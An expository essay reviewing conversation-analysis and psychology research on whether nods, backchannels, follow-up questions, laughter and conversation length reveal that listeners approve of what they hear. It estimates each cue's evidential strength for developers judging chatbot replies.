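Stivers argues that a nod does more than a spoken "mm-hm". In her videotaped stories, she found 40 nods without words. They tended to come just after the teller had let the listener picture the event or had shown how they felt about it. For instance, Katie is telling her dinner guest Taryn about a visit from a friend's parents. When Katie says that the parents came to dinner, Taryn says "mm hm". When Katie acts out her own eager offer to look after their dog, Taryn nods. Stivers concludes that "mm-hm" only helps the story along, while a listener who nods at such a point claims to see the events as the teller does and provisionally takes the teller's side.

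A nod is enough during a story, but at the end the teller wants to hear what the listener thought of it. In one conversation, Tex tells Nick how he and a friend used to ride skateboards down the steepest hills in rock-climbing helmets and thought it was the coolest thing ever. Nick nods. The friend explains what kind of helmets they were and Tex describes how they sat on the head, but Nick offers nothing more, and Tex gives up with "And you could give a damn".

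A larger study of conversations in Finnish, *Nods, vocal continuers, and the perception of empathy in storytelling* (Voutilainen, Henttonen and colleagues, 2018), did not support the contrast between nods and "mm-hm". The researchers analysed 273 stories that women students told one another, and asked three other students to rate how empathetic each listener was. On Stivers's account, nods before the climax should have raised the ratings more than vocal continuers did. When the researchers controlled for all the other responses, they found no clear link between nods and the ratings. Continuers were associated with higher ratings, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

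The raters may have taken attention for empathy, or the Finnish words may carry more feeling than their English counterparts. Such differences exist even within English. Jefferson (2002), in *Is "no" an acknowledgment token?*, found that British speakers freely use "no" as a continuer, while Americans keep it for showing affiliation. The study was also only a rough test of Stivers's idea. Her argument depends on what the teller has just said, but the researchers recorded only whether each part of a story drew at least one nod. The ratings also describe how the listeners came across, which may differ from what they thought.

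### "Yeah" on the way to "no"

The conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz showed in 1984 that people often delay and soften a disagreement, as they do a refusal, and may agree a little before they object. Suppose someone says the new office is lovely. A colleague who dislikes it might answer "Yeah, it's nice", and add after a moment that it's an hour from the nearest station. The "yeah" softens the objection, much as Ann's laugh and compliment softened her refusal to come for coffee.

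Hanlon, Nguyen and Terazawa (2014) cite Pomerantz's observation that people typically show wholehearted agreement with a stronger evaluation than the one they have just heard. For example, one speaker answered a remark about a beautiful day with "Yeh it's just gorgeous". A bare "yeah" is a weaker agreement, and the person who says it has more room to qualify it right afterwards.

Doctors often have to tell whether a person has accepted what they said or only heard it. Stivers (2005), in *Parent resistance to physicians' treatment recommendations*, studied visits to paediatricians by children with coughs, colds and similar infections. Once a doctor has recommended a treatment, both doctor and parent behave as though the parent must accept it before they can move on. An unhappy parent can object or ask for something else, but can also withhold acceptance by staying silent or saying only "mm-hm",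 which the doctor will treat as resistance.

In an invented case, a doctor tells a father that his daughter has a virus and should take some cough syrup. The father says "mm-hm". The doctor adds that the girl's ears and lungs are clear, and the father says nothing. The doctor then says they can talk about antibiotics if the fever is back by Friday, and the father says "okay". He has won a concession without voicing disagreement. His "mm-hm" handed the turn back to the doctor, just as Nancy's "uh huh" handed it back to Hyla in the middle of her story. That suited Hyla, who had more to tell, but the doctor had finished and needed an answer.

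The doctor could be wrong about the father, who may have no objection to cough syrup and just be watching his daughter climb off the examination table. In a companion study of 570 visits, *Non-antibiotic treatment recommendations*, Stivers (2005) found that parents were less likely to resist when the doctor proposed a specific treatment ("I'm gonna give her some cough medicine") than when the doctor ruled one out ("She doesn't need any antibiotics"). Both sentences can describe the same plan, so a parent's reaction may partly be to the wording.

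People who type to a chatbot usually see the whole answer before they reply, so they don't need to encourage it to finish. A typed "mm-hm" after advice may well signal doubt.

### Ranking the responses

None of these studies asked listeners in private whether they approved of what they had heard. The ranking below, from best to worst evidence of approval, is therefore based on what each response commits a listener to, not on measured likelihood ratios.

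| Rank | Response | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stronger evaluation, such as "gorgeous" after "beautiful" | The listener states an opinion that the speaker can hold them to, and goes further than politeness requires |
| 2 | "Wow", "oh no" or a wince | The listener has almost certainly followed the content, but may be reacting to the events and not to the speaker's view of them |
| 3 | A nod in the middle of a story | The listener may be siding with the teller for the time being, though the American and Finnish findings conflict |
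| 4 | "Yeah" | The listener may agree, may only want to speak next, or may be about to object |
| 5 | "Mm-hm" while the speaker is still going | The listener lets the speaker continue, and people who aren't following do this nearly as often, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1 |
| 6 | "Mm-hm" or silence after a recommendation | The speaker needs an acceptance and the listener hasn't given one, so the ratio is probably below 1 |

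"Yeah" would rank much higher as the answer to a direct question. A person who says it when asked "Does that solve your problem?" has given explicit feedback. They may say it only to be polite, but they have answered the question the developer wanted to ask.

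## Does staying on a topic, or in a conversation, show that someone wants to?

A follow-up question takes more thought than a laugh or an "mm-hm", because the person asking it has to use something the other person said. Researchers call this topic uptake, and it is good evidence that someone was listening. But people also take up topics that bore them, drop topics that interest them, and keep talking when they would rather leave.

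### Taking up a topic and dropping it

People often invite each other to supply a topic. Graham Button and Neil Casey described the usual steps in 1984. One person asks an open question such as "What's new?", the other mentions an event, and the first shows interest with something like "Oh really?", which turns the event into a topic. The second person can also give a minimal answer, such as "Not much".

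Someone who gives a minimal answer may still have news to share later. Schegloff and Sacks (1973), in *Opening up Closings*, describe conversations that begin with "What's up", "Not much" and "Nothing", but in which somebody later reports news. They explain that people tend to remember the first topic as the reason for the call, so someone who doesn't want to give their news that much importance can hold it back until it fits something the other person says.

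This habit gives people a reason to take up a topic for their own purposes. In one recording, Ken reminds his companions of an unfinished discussion about why people race cars on the street. After three seconds of silence, he asks whether they remember it. Roger replies that he was in a bad accident the night before, and says that he is "picking up the subject". He does take it up, but to talk about his crash, while Ken wanted to know why people race. At other times, people never find an opening for a topic they want to raise. Schegloff and Sacks mention engineering students at Columbia University who met their dean to air complaints but aired none because, as one told the student newspaper, "The conversation never got around to that."

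A topic can also fade without anyone dropping it. In what Schegloff and Sacks call topic shading, each remark fits the one before but shifts the focus a little. Jefferson showed in 1984 how people use such "stepwise" moves to get away from talk about someone's troubles. Suppose Ben tells Rosa that he has a terrible toothache. She asks if he's seeing the dentist by the station. He says he is, and she asks whether the bakery next door has reopened. Both of her questions follow from what he said, but the conversation has moved from his toothache to a bakery. A program that compared each remark only with the previous one would rate Rosa as an attentive listener throughout.

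More abrupt changes of subject often begin with an acknowledgement. Jefferson's "Caveat Speaker" (1993) describes listeners who say "yeah" or "mm hm" and go straight on to something else. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), a study of students working with an AI assistant in two courses, found similar replies that began with a phrase such as "I understand" and continued with an unrelated question or argument. Some students built on the assistant's contributions early in the dialogue but later challenged it or changed direction more often, so their first few replies would have been a poor guide to what they thought by the end.

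### Why leaving takes two people

Ending a conversation is harder than ending a topic, because nothing in ordinary turn-taking brings the talk to a stop. Schegloff and Sacks point out that a person who stops talking hasn't left the conversation. The other person will hear a silence and may take it for anger or brusqueness.

People end a conversation together, in stages. One says "O.K." or "We-ell" with a falling tone, which adds nothing to the topic and gives the other a chance to bring up anything they have been saving. If the other also says "O.K.", both have passed up the chance to add something, and they can exchange goodbyes. If the other has something to add, the conversation starts up again, sometimes for a long while. In one two-person conversation with an 85-page transcript, the first remark that could have led to a goodbye came on page 20.

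People also give reasons for leaving, often ones that concern the other person. A caller says "I don't wanna tie up your phone", and someone receiving a call says it must be costing the caller a lot of money. The real reason may be boredom, which neither remark reveals.

A word of agreement such as "okay" near the end of a conversation is poor evidence that someone accepts what they have just heard, because they may only be agreeing to end the conversation. In one call, a man learns that the woman he wanted to invite is going out to dinner. He tells her to get her clothes on and collect some of that free food, and says they'll make it another time. She answers, "Okay then Jack", and they say goodbye. As Schegloff and Sacks note, she has agreed to end the call, and it would be odd to treat her answer as a commitment to get dressed.

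### How often conversations end on time

If leaving takes this much cooperation, people may stay longer than they want to. Adam Mastroianni, then a doctoral student in psychology at Harvard, tested this with his colleagues and describes the work in *Do conversations end when people want them to?*, on his blog Experimental History. They first asked 806 people online about their most recent conversation, usually with someone they knew well, including how long it had lasted and whether and when they had felt ready for it to end. People who had never felt ready estimated how much longer they would have liked to talk.

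An outside event, such as the arrival of a boss, could have ended some of those conversations, and the survey captured only one side of each. So the researchers brought 183 pairs of people into a laboratory and told them to talk about whatever they liked for between 1 and 45 minutes. Participants who finished early had other tasks to do, so they couldn't go home sooner by ending the conversation. Fifty-seven pairs were still talking at 45 minutes, when the researchers stopped them. The main analysis leaves these pairs out, but including them didn't change the results.

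| | Survey | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 806 | 252 |
| Said it ended when they wanted | 17% | 16% |
| Said it went on too long | 48% | 52% |
| Said it ended too soon | 34% | 31% |
| Average gap between actual and desired length | 7 minutes (56%) | 7 minutes (46%) |

According to Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* (2021), about 2% of the laboratory conversations ended when both people wanted, and 30% ended when at least one did. So 28% ended when exactly one person wanted, and 70% when neither did. The Gazette also reports that both people wanted to stop sooner in 46% of the conversations and both wanted to go on in 10%. But Mastroianni writes that the two partners had the same complaint, too long or too short, "almost half the time", which is less than the combined 56%. The 46% probably includes people who became ready to stop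 just as the conversation ended.

Conversation partners differed by 10 minutes on average in how long they wanted to talk, and their guesses about when the other person had wanted to leave were off by 9 minutes. Mastroianni doubts that any particular sign shows that someone wants to leave. People who want to leave glance away, shift in their seats and say "yep" or "wow", but they also do these things at other times.

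Schroeder (2021), in *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor*, objects that a wish to leave may pass, since boredom can quickly give way to interest. The researchers had already heard a similar criticism and ran another study to check. Of the people who had felt ready to leave, 91% said they kept feeling that way until the end. Schroeder also suggests that leaving early can be a mistake, because people might have got more out of the conversation by staying. That may be true, but a developer who counts minutes is trying to find out what people wanted rather than what was good for them.

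The laboratory participants rated their enjoyment at 5.41 out of 7 on average, so these results don't show that people suffered through the conversations. In one recording, a woman asks about financial aid paperwork, her partner says she doesn't get financial aid, and after a silence one of them plays with her coffee cup and remarks that it is very loud. That pair talked for the full 45 minutes, and Mastroianni reports that they and others like them enjoyed themselves a lot. People who said the conversation ended too soon were as happy as those who said it ended on time, and only those who found it too long were less happy.

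The Conversation (2021) takes the 2% as a reason to celebrate, because it shows people cooperating until they can part without offence. On either reading, a conversation's length is weak evidence that people wanted to stay in it. By the time a typical conversation ended, about half the people in it had been ready to leave for a while, and nearly a third would have liked to stay.

### Follow-up questions and liking

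The best-known evidence in favour of follow-up questions is in *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, by Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017). In their first experiment, 199 pairs of strangers got to know each other by text message for 15 minutes. The researchers secretly told one person in each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. Partners liked the people who asked many questions better, rating them 5.79 on a seven-point scale, against 5.31 for those who asked few. In a second experiment, with 169 pairs, the researchers instructed both people and found a smaller difference in the same direction, 6.02 against 5.79.

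Assistants then sorted the questions. About 41% were follow-ups, which ask the partner to expand on what they just said. Another 28% switched to a new topic, and 19% returned a question the partner had asked, as in "How about you?" Only the rate of follow-ups predicted how much the partner liked the asker.

These results all concern how much people like someone who asks them questions, but a developer who counts a user's follow-ups wants to know whether the user liked what they heard. In the first experiment, people told to ask many questions liked their partners about as much as people told to ask few (5.76 and 5.67, a difference well within chance). So asking more questions didn't make the askers fonder of their partners. People who ask questions unprompted may still do so because they like the other person, but this experiment couldn't test that because the researchers decided how many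 questions people should ask.

Speed dating is closer to ordinary life. Huang and colleagues used recordings of 110 men and women who each went on 15 to 19 four-minute dates and noted after each one whether they wanted a second date with that person. A program trained on the hand-sorted questions identified follow-up questions with 87% accuracy in tests. Daters who asked more follow-up questions received more offers of a second date. The researchers estimated that a difference of 8% in the rate of follow-up questions was associated with one more offer in an evening of 20 dates.

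However, the link mainly reflected differences between the people asking. The best predictor of how many follow-ups someone asked on one date was how many they asked on their other dates (a correlation of 0.56). When the researchers also took account of each asker's general popularity, they no longer found a clear link between follow-ups and success. Someone who asks a lot of follow-up questions on a date may just do so with everyone. Each dater also recorded whether they wanted a second date, so the data could show whether people ask more follow-ups of partners they like, but the published models predict only the other person's decision.

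Kluger and Malloy (2019), in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, reanalysed the speed-dating data and reached different conclusions. Huang and colleagues replied that the critique contained basic mistakes. The dispute doesn't affect the two experiments. *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* (2025) reports that an independent audit found several small reporting errors in Huang and colleagues' article but upheld its conclusions.

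Another of their findings is relevant to paid annotators, who judge conversations they took no part in. When 612 outsiders read transcripts from the second experiment, they slightly preferred the people who answered many questions to the people who asked them.

### Measuring uptake automatically

To count uptake in thousands of conversations, researchers need a program that recognises it. Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, built one for teachers and pupils. They define uptake by how much a reply depends on the remark before it. The program reads a pupil's remark and a possible reply from a teacher, and estimates the probability that this is the real reply and not one drawn at random from other exchanges. The easier it is to tell the real reply from random ones, the higher the score, which has the technical name pointwise Jensen-Shannon divergence:

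score = log 2 + ½ × (log of the probability that the real reply is real + average log of the probability that a random reply is random)

If the program can only guess, both probabilities are 50% and the score is 0. If both are 90%, the score is about 0.59, close to the maximum of 0.69. Suppose a pupil says she got seven because she added the three twice. The reply "Why did you add it twice?" scores high because it would make little sense after most other remarks, while "Good, now open your books" scores near zero because it could follow almost anything.

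Demszky and colleagues compared their scores with experts' judgements of exchanges from American mathematics lessons. A much simpler measure, the share of the pupil's words that the teacher repeats, captured a good deal of uptake. But they found that their score did better, because it also detected rewordings and answers to questions. In three sets of educational data, their score was higher where the instruction was better, while the simpler measures were not.

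The program rates a teacher's reply only when the pupil's remark is at least five words long, according to *Edu-ConvoKit* (2024), a software library that includes the score. It therefore skips replies to short answers such as "seven". The score also doesn't measure whether the teacher approved. "No, you can't add the three twice" should score high because it depends heavily on what the pupil said, while "Excellent!" should score low. This is sensible for finding good teaching, since a specific correction helps a pupil more than routine praise. But a developer who used the score to measure approval would sometimes rate a correction as more approving than praise.

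Counting borrowed words has a similar weakness. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) measures how often language learners reuse a human or AI partner's vocabulary and grammatical patterns. It first records each learner speaking alone to find out which words they already use, but still cautions that some of the overlap may arise because the learner and the partner are looking at the same picture.

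### When the partner is a chatbot

People can close a chatbot's window in the middle of an answer without negotiating a goodbye or giving offence. This removes the main reason Mastroianni's participants might have stayed too long. If someone chats with a bot for company for an hour every evening, that hour is probably better evidence of enjoyment than an hour with a colleague would be, unless the developer has trained the bot to draw conversations out.

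People who want something done may also stay in a conversation because they haven't got it yet. Suppose Rosa, who lives in Scotland, asks a chatbot how to recover her deposit, and it explains the rules for England. She asks about Scotland, gets a vague answer, and asks which office to write to. Her two follow-ups build closely on the chatbot's answers, but she needs them only because the first answer was wrong. Had it been right, she might have left without replying. In the speed-dating study, Huang and colleagues set aside questions that asked a partner to repeat something, which made up only 1.3% of the total. A developer can't assume that attempts to fix a failed exchange are as rare when people want a usable answer from a chatbot.

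If repairs are common enough, a follow-up is evidence against approval. In an example with invented numbers, users approve of 60% of answers, as before, and ask a follow-up after 30% of the answers they approve of and 45% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 0.67, so a follow-up lowers the estimated chance of approval from 60% to 50%.

Sorting follow-ups by how they respond to the previous answer could separate some of these cases. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) uses an automatic judge to place each student's message to a tutoring chatbot on a five-point scale. Towards one end, students answer the chatbot's prompt and add a thought or question of their own in the same direction. Next to the other end, they ignore the prompt and ask something else, and at the very end, they reject the chatbot's approach and demand a different one. Messages at either end may well be questions.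 But the scale measures who directs the conversation, and a student may follow the chatbot's lead because they trust it or because they don't know what else to ask.

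## How well do the cues predict what people say they felt?

Conversation analysts rarely know what the people they record privately thought. Psychologists and computer scientists have asked participants, mostly by having strangers talk and then judge the conversation without seeing each other's answers.

### Half an hour with a stranger

*The CANDOR corpus* (Reece, Cooney and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the largest collections of this kind, which AI researchers have since used to build reward models. In 2020 the team recruited adults across the United States, paired them by availability, and paid each about $15 for a video call and the surveys. They asked each pair to talk for at least 25 minutes as if they had just met at a social event. The corpus contains 1,656 usable calls by 1,456 people, or about 850 hours of talk. After each call, both people rated how much they had enjoyed it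 on a nine-point scale and answered many other questions about their mood, the conversation and their partner.

The longer people usually waited before taking their turn, the less their partners enjoyed the call. This pattern came from people who tended to leave a gap. When their average gap was a second longer, their partner's enjoyment was about one point lower. Among people who tended to start before the other had finished, the amount of overlap made no clear difference. But half of all gaps were shorter than 0.38 seconds, so the differences between people mostly correspond to a fraction of a point in enjoyment.

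The results also depend on what counts as a turn. When a program counted a new turn only after the speaker had finished a sentence, people who enjoyed the call more took longer turns. This link was no longer clear with a cruder program that counted a new turn whenever the other person made a sound, including "yeah".

Each person also ranked their partner as a conversationalist among the last 100 people they had talked to. Reece and colleagues found that the quarter ranked highest spoke about 3% faster than the quarter ranked lowest and varied their loudness more from turn to turn. They nodded during 4 percentage points more of their partner's turns, and a program that reads facial expressions gave them a 3.5-point higher chance of looking happy as they listened. But they also shook their heads during 3 points more of the turns, so Reece and colleagues interpret the head movements as engagement,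 not just positivity.

Highly ranked conversationalists didn't always stay on topic. They mixed replies that were close in meaning to the previous turn with replies that were far from it. In one call, D remarks that it is about 32 degrees. K says "Yeah, exactly. Okay", warns that a random question is coming, and asks how often D, who is from Wisconsin, goes to fish fries. Reece and colleagues admire this as a skilful rescue of a dull exchange, but a program that measured topic uptake would probably give it a low score. *Pink noise in dyads' semantic similarity trajectories predicts conversation enjoyment* uses the same calls and links enjoyment to how closely the rise and fall in similarity between turns follows pink noise, a pattern of large slow swings with smaller quick ones on top.

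Most of these findings link one person's behaviour to the other person's opinion. They suggest that people like a partner who nods and smiles, but a developer wants to know what the person nodding or smiling thinks. The experiments on follow-up questions had the same limitation.

### Predicting the rating of a whole call

In *Acoustic and Facial Markers of Perceived Conversational Success in Spontaneous Speech*, Withanage, Redcay and Espy-Wilson (2026) looked for signs that a call had gone well for both people. They combined 11 CANDOR survey questions, mostly about mood, enjoyment and liking, into a single score, then compared 91 calls with very high scores to 35 with very low ones. The high-scoring calls had more turns and shorter pauses, and the two speakers' loudness was closer from one turn to the next.

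The paper's figures don't support its further claim that matching smiles are a robust marker of success. Raising the upper lip, one of the muscle movements involved in smiling, had an average correlation between partners of 0.42 in the successful calls and 0.35 in the others. But the researchers tested 17 facial movements, and none of the differences was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They had also considered two ways of scoring success and kept the one on which the cues separated good calls from bad ones more clearly, which made it easier to find a link.

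In *Multi modal perceived conversation success prediction for spontaneous autistic and non-autistic dyadic interactions*, Withanage, Jones and colleagues (2026) then tried the harder test of predicting scores for calls their model had not seen. They used 500 CANDOR calls and measured pitch, loudness, turn-taking, facial movements and the coordination of tongue and lips. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

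| What the model used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it guessed the average score every time) | 0.114 |
| Pitch, loudness, facial movements or articulation, each alone | about 0.115 |
| Turn-taking alone | 0.110 |
| Length of the call alone | 0.110 |
| All five kinds of behaviour, without length | 0.113 |
| All five kinds of behaviour and length | 0.109 |

The full model reduced the error by less than 5%, and most of that reduction came from the length of the call. Length may be more informative here than in most conversations, because people were free to stop or continue after 25 minutes.

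The predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.31. If both follow a bell curve, a correlation of *r* can be turned into the chance that the model correctly picks the better-rated of two calls:

chance = ½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

For 0.31, this comes to 60%, compared with 50% by chance. That gain can help a researcher study what generally goes with a good conversation, but the model would still be wrong about two in every five pairs.

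The score also hides disagreement, because it averages the two people's ratings. *Time is On My Side* (2025) describes a CANDOR call in which both people heard the same pauses and laughs but rated their enjoyment differently. One rated it 9 out of 9, and thought that nothing had gone wrong and that their partner had enjoyed it too. The partner rated it 5 and complained that there hadn't been "much of a two way street".

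Signs of success may also change with the setting. Withanage and colleagues examined a separate set of 62 five-minute face-to-face conversations. They found that when both partners were autistic or neither was, the best-rated conversations had fewer turns than the worst-rated, whereas in the CANDOR calls the best-rated had more. One possible reason is that the CANDOR comparison used the total number of turns, and a longer call has room for more.

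### A private yes or no

Speed dating comes closer to what a developer needs. *Making the Connection* (McFarland, Jurafsky and Rawlings, 2013) analysed 947 four-minute dates between graduate students at an American university. Huang and colleagues later counted follow-up questions in dates from the same events. After each date, both people rated how well they had "clicked" from 1 to 10 and recorded whether they wanted to see each other again. They had a reason to be honest, since the organisers passed on email addresses only when both said yes. Men said yes to 56% of their dates and women to 37%.

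The recordings show what each person did, so the researchers could test whether people's own behaviour predicted their own decision. The table gives odds ratios. A figure of 1.38 means that when a person showed a cue one standard deviation more than average, the odds of that person saying yes were 1.38 times as high. The model holds constant the other cues and traits such as height and weight. Figures marked "n.s." missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

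| What the person deciding did more of | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Laughed | 1.38 | 1.15 n.s. |
| Laughed straight after the partner's laugh | 0.95 n.s. | 0.86 n.s. |
| Said things like "That's awesome!" | 0.88 n.s. | 0.79 |
| Asked questions | 0.92 n.s. | 0.84 n.s. |
| Said "I", "me" or "my" | 1.12 n.s. | 1.37 |
| Varied their loudness | 1.20 n.s. | 1.31 |
| Spoke with a higher top pitch | 1.20 n.s. | 1.46 |

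Men's laughter was a real but modest sign of interest. A man who laughed three or four times more than average during a four-minute date had roughly a 64% chance of saying yes, up from 56%. Women laughed two to three more times per date than men, but how often they laughed didn't clearly predict their decision.

Women who made one more appreciative remark than average had about a 32% chance of saying yes to a second date, down from 37%. This is surprising, since a remark like "That's awesome!" states a favourable opinion. McFarland and colleagues found that on dates that went well, the woman usually told stories about herself and the man supported her with sympathy and praise. One explanation, then, is that a woman who keeps praising may be on a date where the man does the talking. Her praise may also have been sincere, since it is possible to admire someone's trip to Peru without wanting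 to see him again. A yes to a second date is a judgement of the person, and it depends heavily on physical attraction. A woman's weight was more strongly associated with a man's yes than any conversational cue from either of them.

Women who asked more questions were also clearly less likely to say yes, with an odds ratio of 0.74 before the researchers took account of other behaviour. In dates that had gone badly, the researchers found women asking questions to keep the conversation going, and men with nothing to say asking "Where are you from?" or "What major are you?" This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' findings, because they separated follow-ups from other questions and looked at how the partner felt about the person asking.

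Women were more likely to say yes to men who interrupted them. To find out why, the researchers examined 100 interruptions from the dates on which women felt they had clicked most, and judged 80 to 90 of them supportive. In one, a woman begins "So are you almost—" and the man finishes "On my way out, yeah". A program that treated interruptions as rude would have underrated those dates.

McFarland and colleagues found no clear link between clicking and several other cues, including the number of backchannels such as "uh-huh" and how often people reused the content words from their partner's last turn, a rough measure of topic uptake. They also separated laughs at the start of a turn, which they expected to be aimed at the partner, from laughs in the middle or at the end, which they expected to be about the speaker's own words. Neither type predicted clicking. A laugh's position may still matter,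 but this simple division didn't show it.

Some of the significant results are probably flukes. The final model of people's decisions contains 76 estimates for cues, counting men and women separately and including the partner's behaviour. If no cue had any effect, about four estimates would pass the usual significance threshold by chance, but eleven did. Some cues therefore do predict decisions, but any result near the threshold, including those for men's laughter and women's praise, needs confirmation from other data. The recordings had no video, so they missed silent laughs and smiles.

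The clicking score, which came from asking people directly, predicted a yes better than the cues did. When a person's own score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a yes were 5.7 times as high for men and 4.1 times as high for women. On the same rough calculation as before, that would raise the chance of a yes from 56% to 88% for men and from 37% to 70% for women. Once the researchers added the clicking score to the model, none of the cues contributed significantly. The partner's clicking score made no difference either.

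### How well people judge each other

The same speed daters were worse than a program at recognizing partners who said they had flirted, even though the daters could also see faces and gestures. They rated how often they and their partner had flirted on each date. *It's Not You, it's Me* (Ranganath, Jurafsky and McFarland, 2009) took the speakers with the highest and lowest tenth of ratings for their own flirting and tested who could tell the two groups apart. Men judged women correctly 56% of the time, and women judged men correctly 62% of the time. The program, which had only the sound and the transcript, was correct 71.5% of the time for women and 69% for men. Both men and women who said they were flirting laughed more. Women who said they were flirting also used fewer backchannels and fewer appreciative remarks.

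The program's accuracy shows how to calculate the strength of evidence from a cue, although flirting isn't the same as approval. If the program is right about 71.5% of the women who are flirting and 71.5% of those who aren't, it flags 71.5% of the first group and 28.5% of the second, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Half of the women in the test were flirting, so a flagged woman had a 71.5% chance of flirting. If only one woman in ten were flirting, the prior odds would be 1 to 9 and the posterior odds 2.5 to 9, or a 22% chance. The real chance would probably be lower, because the test left out everyone with a middling rating, and they are the hardest to classify.

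Ranganath and colleagues conclude that people largely project their own intentions onto their partner, which may explain why the daters did so badly. Daters' ratings of how much their partner was flirting had a correlation of 0.73 with their ratings of their own flirting, but only 0.15 with the partner's own rating. For friendliness, the correlation with the partner's own rating was only 0.05. After one date, the man rated his own flirting 8 and the woman's 7, while she rated both 1.

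People also tend to be too pessimistic about what others think of them. Erica Boothby, Gus Cooney and two colleagues named this the "liking gap" in 2018. After a conversation, participants rated how much they liked their partner and guessed how much their partner liked them. On average, the guesses were too low. The researchers found the gap among strangers in a laboratory, members of the public at a workshop, and first-year students who shared accommodation, where it lasted for months. Reece and colleagues note that people similarly underestimate how much a partner enjoyed their company.

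So speakers can't reliably judge how much a listener likes them from the listener's smiles and laughs. The speaker may discount honest signs of warmth as politeness, or the signs may be too ambiguous to read. The averages can't show which is true. Either way, a researcher who wants to know what the listener thought should ask the listener rather than rely on the speaker's impression.

### Laughing together

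Shared laughter seems likely to predict what people say they felt better than one person's laugh does, because two people take part in it. Laura Kurtz and Sara Algoe tested this in 2015 by filming 71 heterosexual couples as they described how they first met. Couples who spent more of the conversation laughing at the same time reported a closer, more supportive and generally better relationship, even after the researchers accounted for all the other laughter.

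This supports the analysts who described shared laughter as a sign of intimacy, and it is a reason to count joint laughs separately. But the partners were rating a relationship that began before the recording. A happy couple may laugh together at an old story because they are already happy, so the study doesn't show that they approved of what was said just before each laugh.

The evidence from first meetings is less encouraging. McFarland and colleagues counted the turns in which one person laughed right after the other. Considered alone, these echoes were associated with the man saying yes, whether he echoed her laugh (odds ratio 1.23) or she echoed his (1.35). Neither link remained clear once the model included the other cues and traits. Women's decisions weren't clearly linked to either kind of echo, although women felt they had clicked better with men who echoed their laughter.

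### Spontaneous and deliberate laughs

The trouble may be that a count combines spontaneous laughs with polite ones. If the two sound different, a program could count only the spontaneous ones.

Spontaneous and deliberate laughs sound somewhat different. In 2014 Gregory Bryant and Athena Aktipis compared spontaneous laughs from conversations between friends with laughs that people produced on request. Listeners could tell them apart better than chance. Speeding the laughs up made all of them seem more real. When the laughs were slowed down a great deal, listeners could no longer distinguish the spontaneous ones from animal calls, but they still recognised the deliberate ones as human. Bryant and Aktipis concluded that the two kinds probably come from different systems of vocal control. In 2016 Nadine Lavan, Sophie Scott and Carolyn McGettigan found that spontaneous laughs were longer and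 higher in pitch, while deliberate ones sounded more nasal.

Bryant and a large group of colleagues then played 36 laughs by English-speaking women to 884 people in 21 societies. Average accuracy ranged from 56% to 69% across societies, so listeners everywhere could hear a difference but often got it wrong. The task may also have been easier than the one a developer faces, because a person who laughs at a researcher's request has nothing to laugh about, while a person who laughs politely at a friend's story is usually at least in a friendly mood.

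Even a detector that perfectly identified deliberate laughs would not measure approval, because people can laugh deliberately and still approve. Suppose Ben suggests that Rosa ring the tenants' advice line, and adds a feeble joke about the hold music. She thinks the advice is excellent, and deliberately laughs at the joke to be nice to him.

A spontaneous laugh can also come at the speaker's expense. Wesley seems to have burst out laughing at his sister's plea for a bigger allowance, and nothing suggests that he was pretending. In a series of experiments reported in *Making Light of Troubles*, Zeamer (2014) found that the talk just before a laugh tends to be surprising and to suggest that somebody is at fault. She proposes that a person who laughs is marking something awkward as not serious and inviting others to agree. If they don't agree, the laugh can exclude or belittle them. People may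 therefore laugh sincerely at an answer because it is bad.

An example with invented numbers shows how weak the sound of a laugh can be as evidence of the opinion behind it. Suppose 70% of the laughs that follow approved replies are spontaneous, compared with 50% of those that follow other replies. Suppose also that a detector correctly classifies 69% of laughs of either type, the best average among the 21 societies. It will classify a laugh as spontaneous 57.6% of the time after an approved reply (0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.31) and 50% of the time after another reply, a likelihood ratio of 1.15. If people approved of 60% of the replies they laughed at, a "spontaneous" result would raise the estimated probability of approval from 60% to 63%.

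### From an average to a single reply

A cue can have a well-established link with enjoyment and still reveal almost nothing about one remark. For example, Reece and colleagues had more than half a million turns from the CANDOR calls, enough to detect a difference of 4 percentage points in nodding between the most and least popular conversationalists. The starting rate has to be invented, so suppose the least popular nodded during 30% of turns and the most popular during 34%. The likelihood ratio for a nod would be 1.13. Someone who started from even odds and saw a single nod would be 53% sure that it came from a member of the popular group.

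Weak evidence can build up over a conversation, but more slowly than it would if each laugh were independent. Ten independent laughs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.15, would have a combined ratio of about 4, enough to raise a 60% chance of approval to 86%. But laughs in the same conversation are rarely independent. A nervous person may laugh ten times for the same reason, in which case the tenth laugh adds hardly any evidence to the first.

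When McFarland and colleagues repeated their speed-dating analysis with only the first minute of each date, the links between cues and clicking were much weaker. The links grew stronger with each added minute. Even over the full four minutes, the cues accounted for only 7.5% of the variation in how well people felt they had clicked, on top of the 15% that the daters' traits explained.

A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot doesn't need to judge every reaction correctly. Over 100,000 conversations, most of the random errors cancel out, so even a small difference in how often people laugh will be measurable. But a larger sample doesn't remove errors that all point the same way. If the new version gets more laughs because it makes more ridiculous mistakes, more conversations will only make the developer more confident in the wrong version.

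## Does the same cue mean the same thing from everyone?

Some people laugh or say "yeah" far more readily than others, and one person may laugh harder at a manager's joke than at the same joke from a friend. Because people don't all laugh for the same reasons, a single likelihood ratio for laughter can't hold for everyone.

### Laughing at the boss's jokes

Stillman, Baumeister and DeWall (2007), in *What's so funny about not having money?*, tested whether having little power makes people laugh more. Participants laughed more at an interviewer's jokes when the interviewer controlled how much cash they would receive. In a second experiment, people who expected somebody else to decide their reward laughed more than people with high power, even when they were alone. They also laughed more at a co-worker who had as little power as they did. Flattery doesn't explain these later results. Stillman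 and colleagues conclude that people in a weak position want friends and laugh more as a result.

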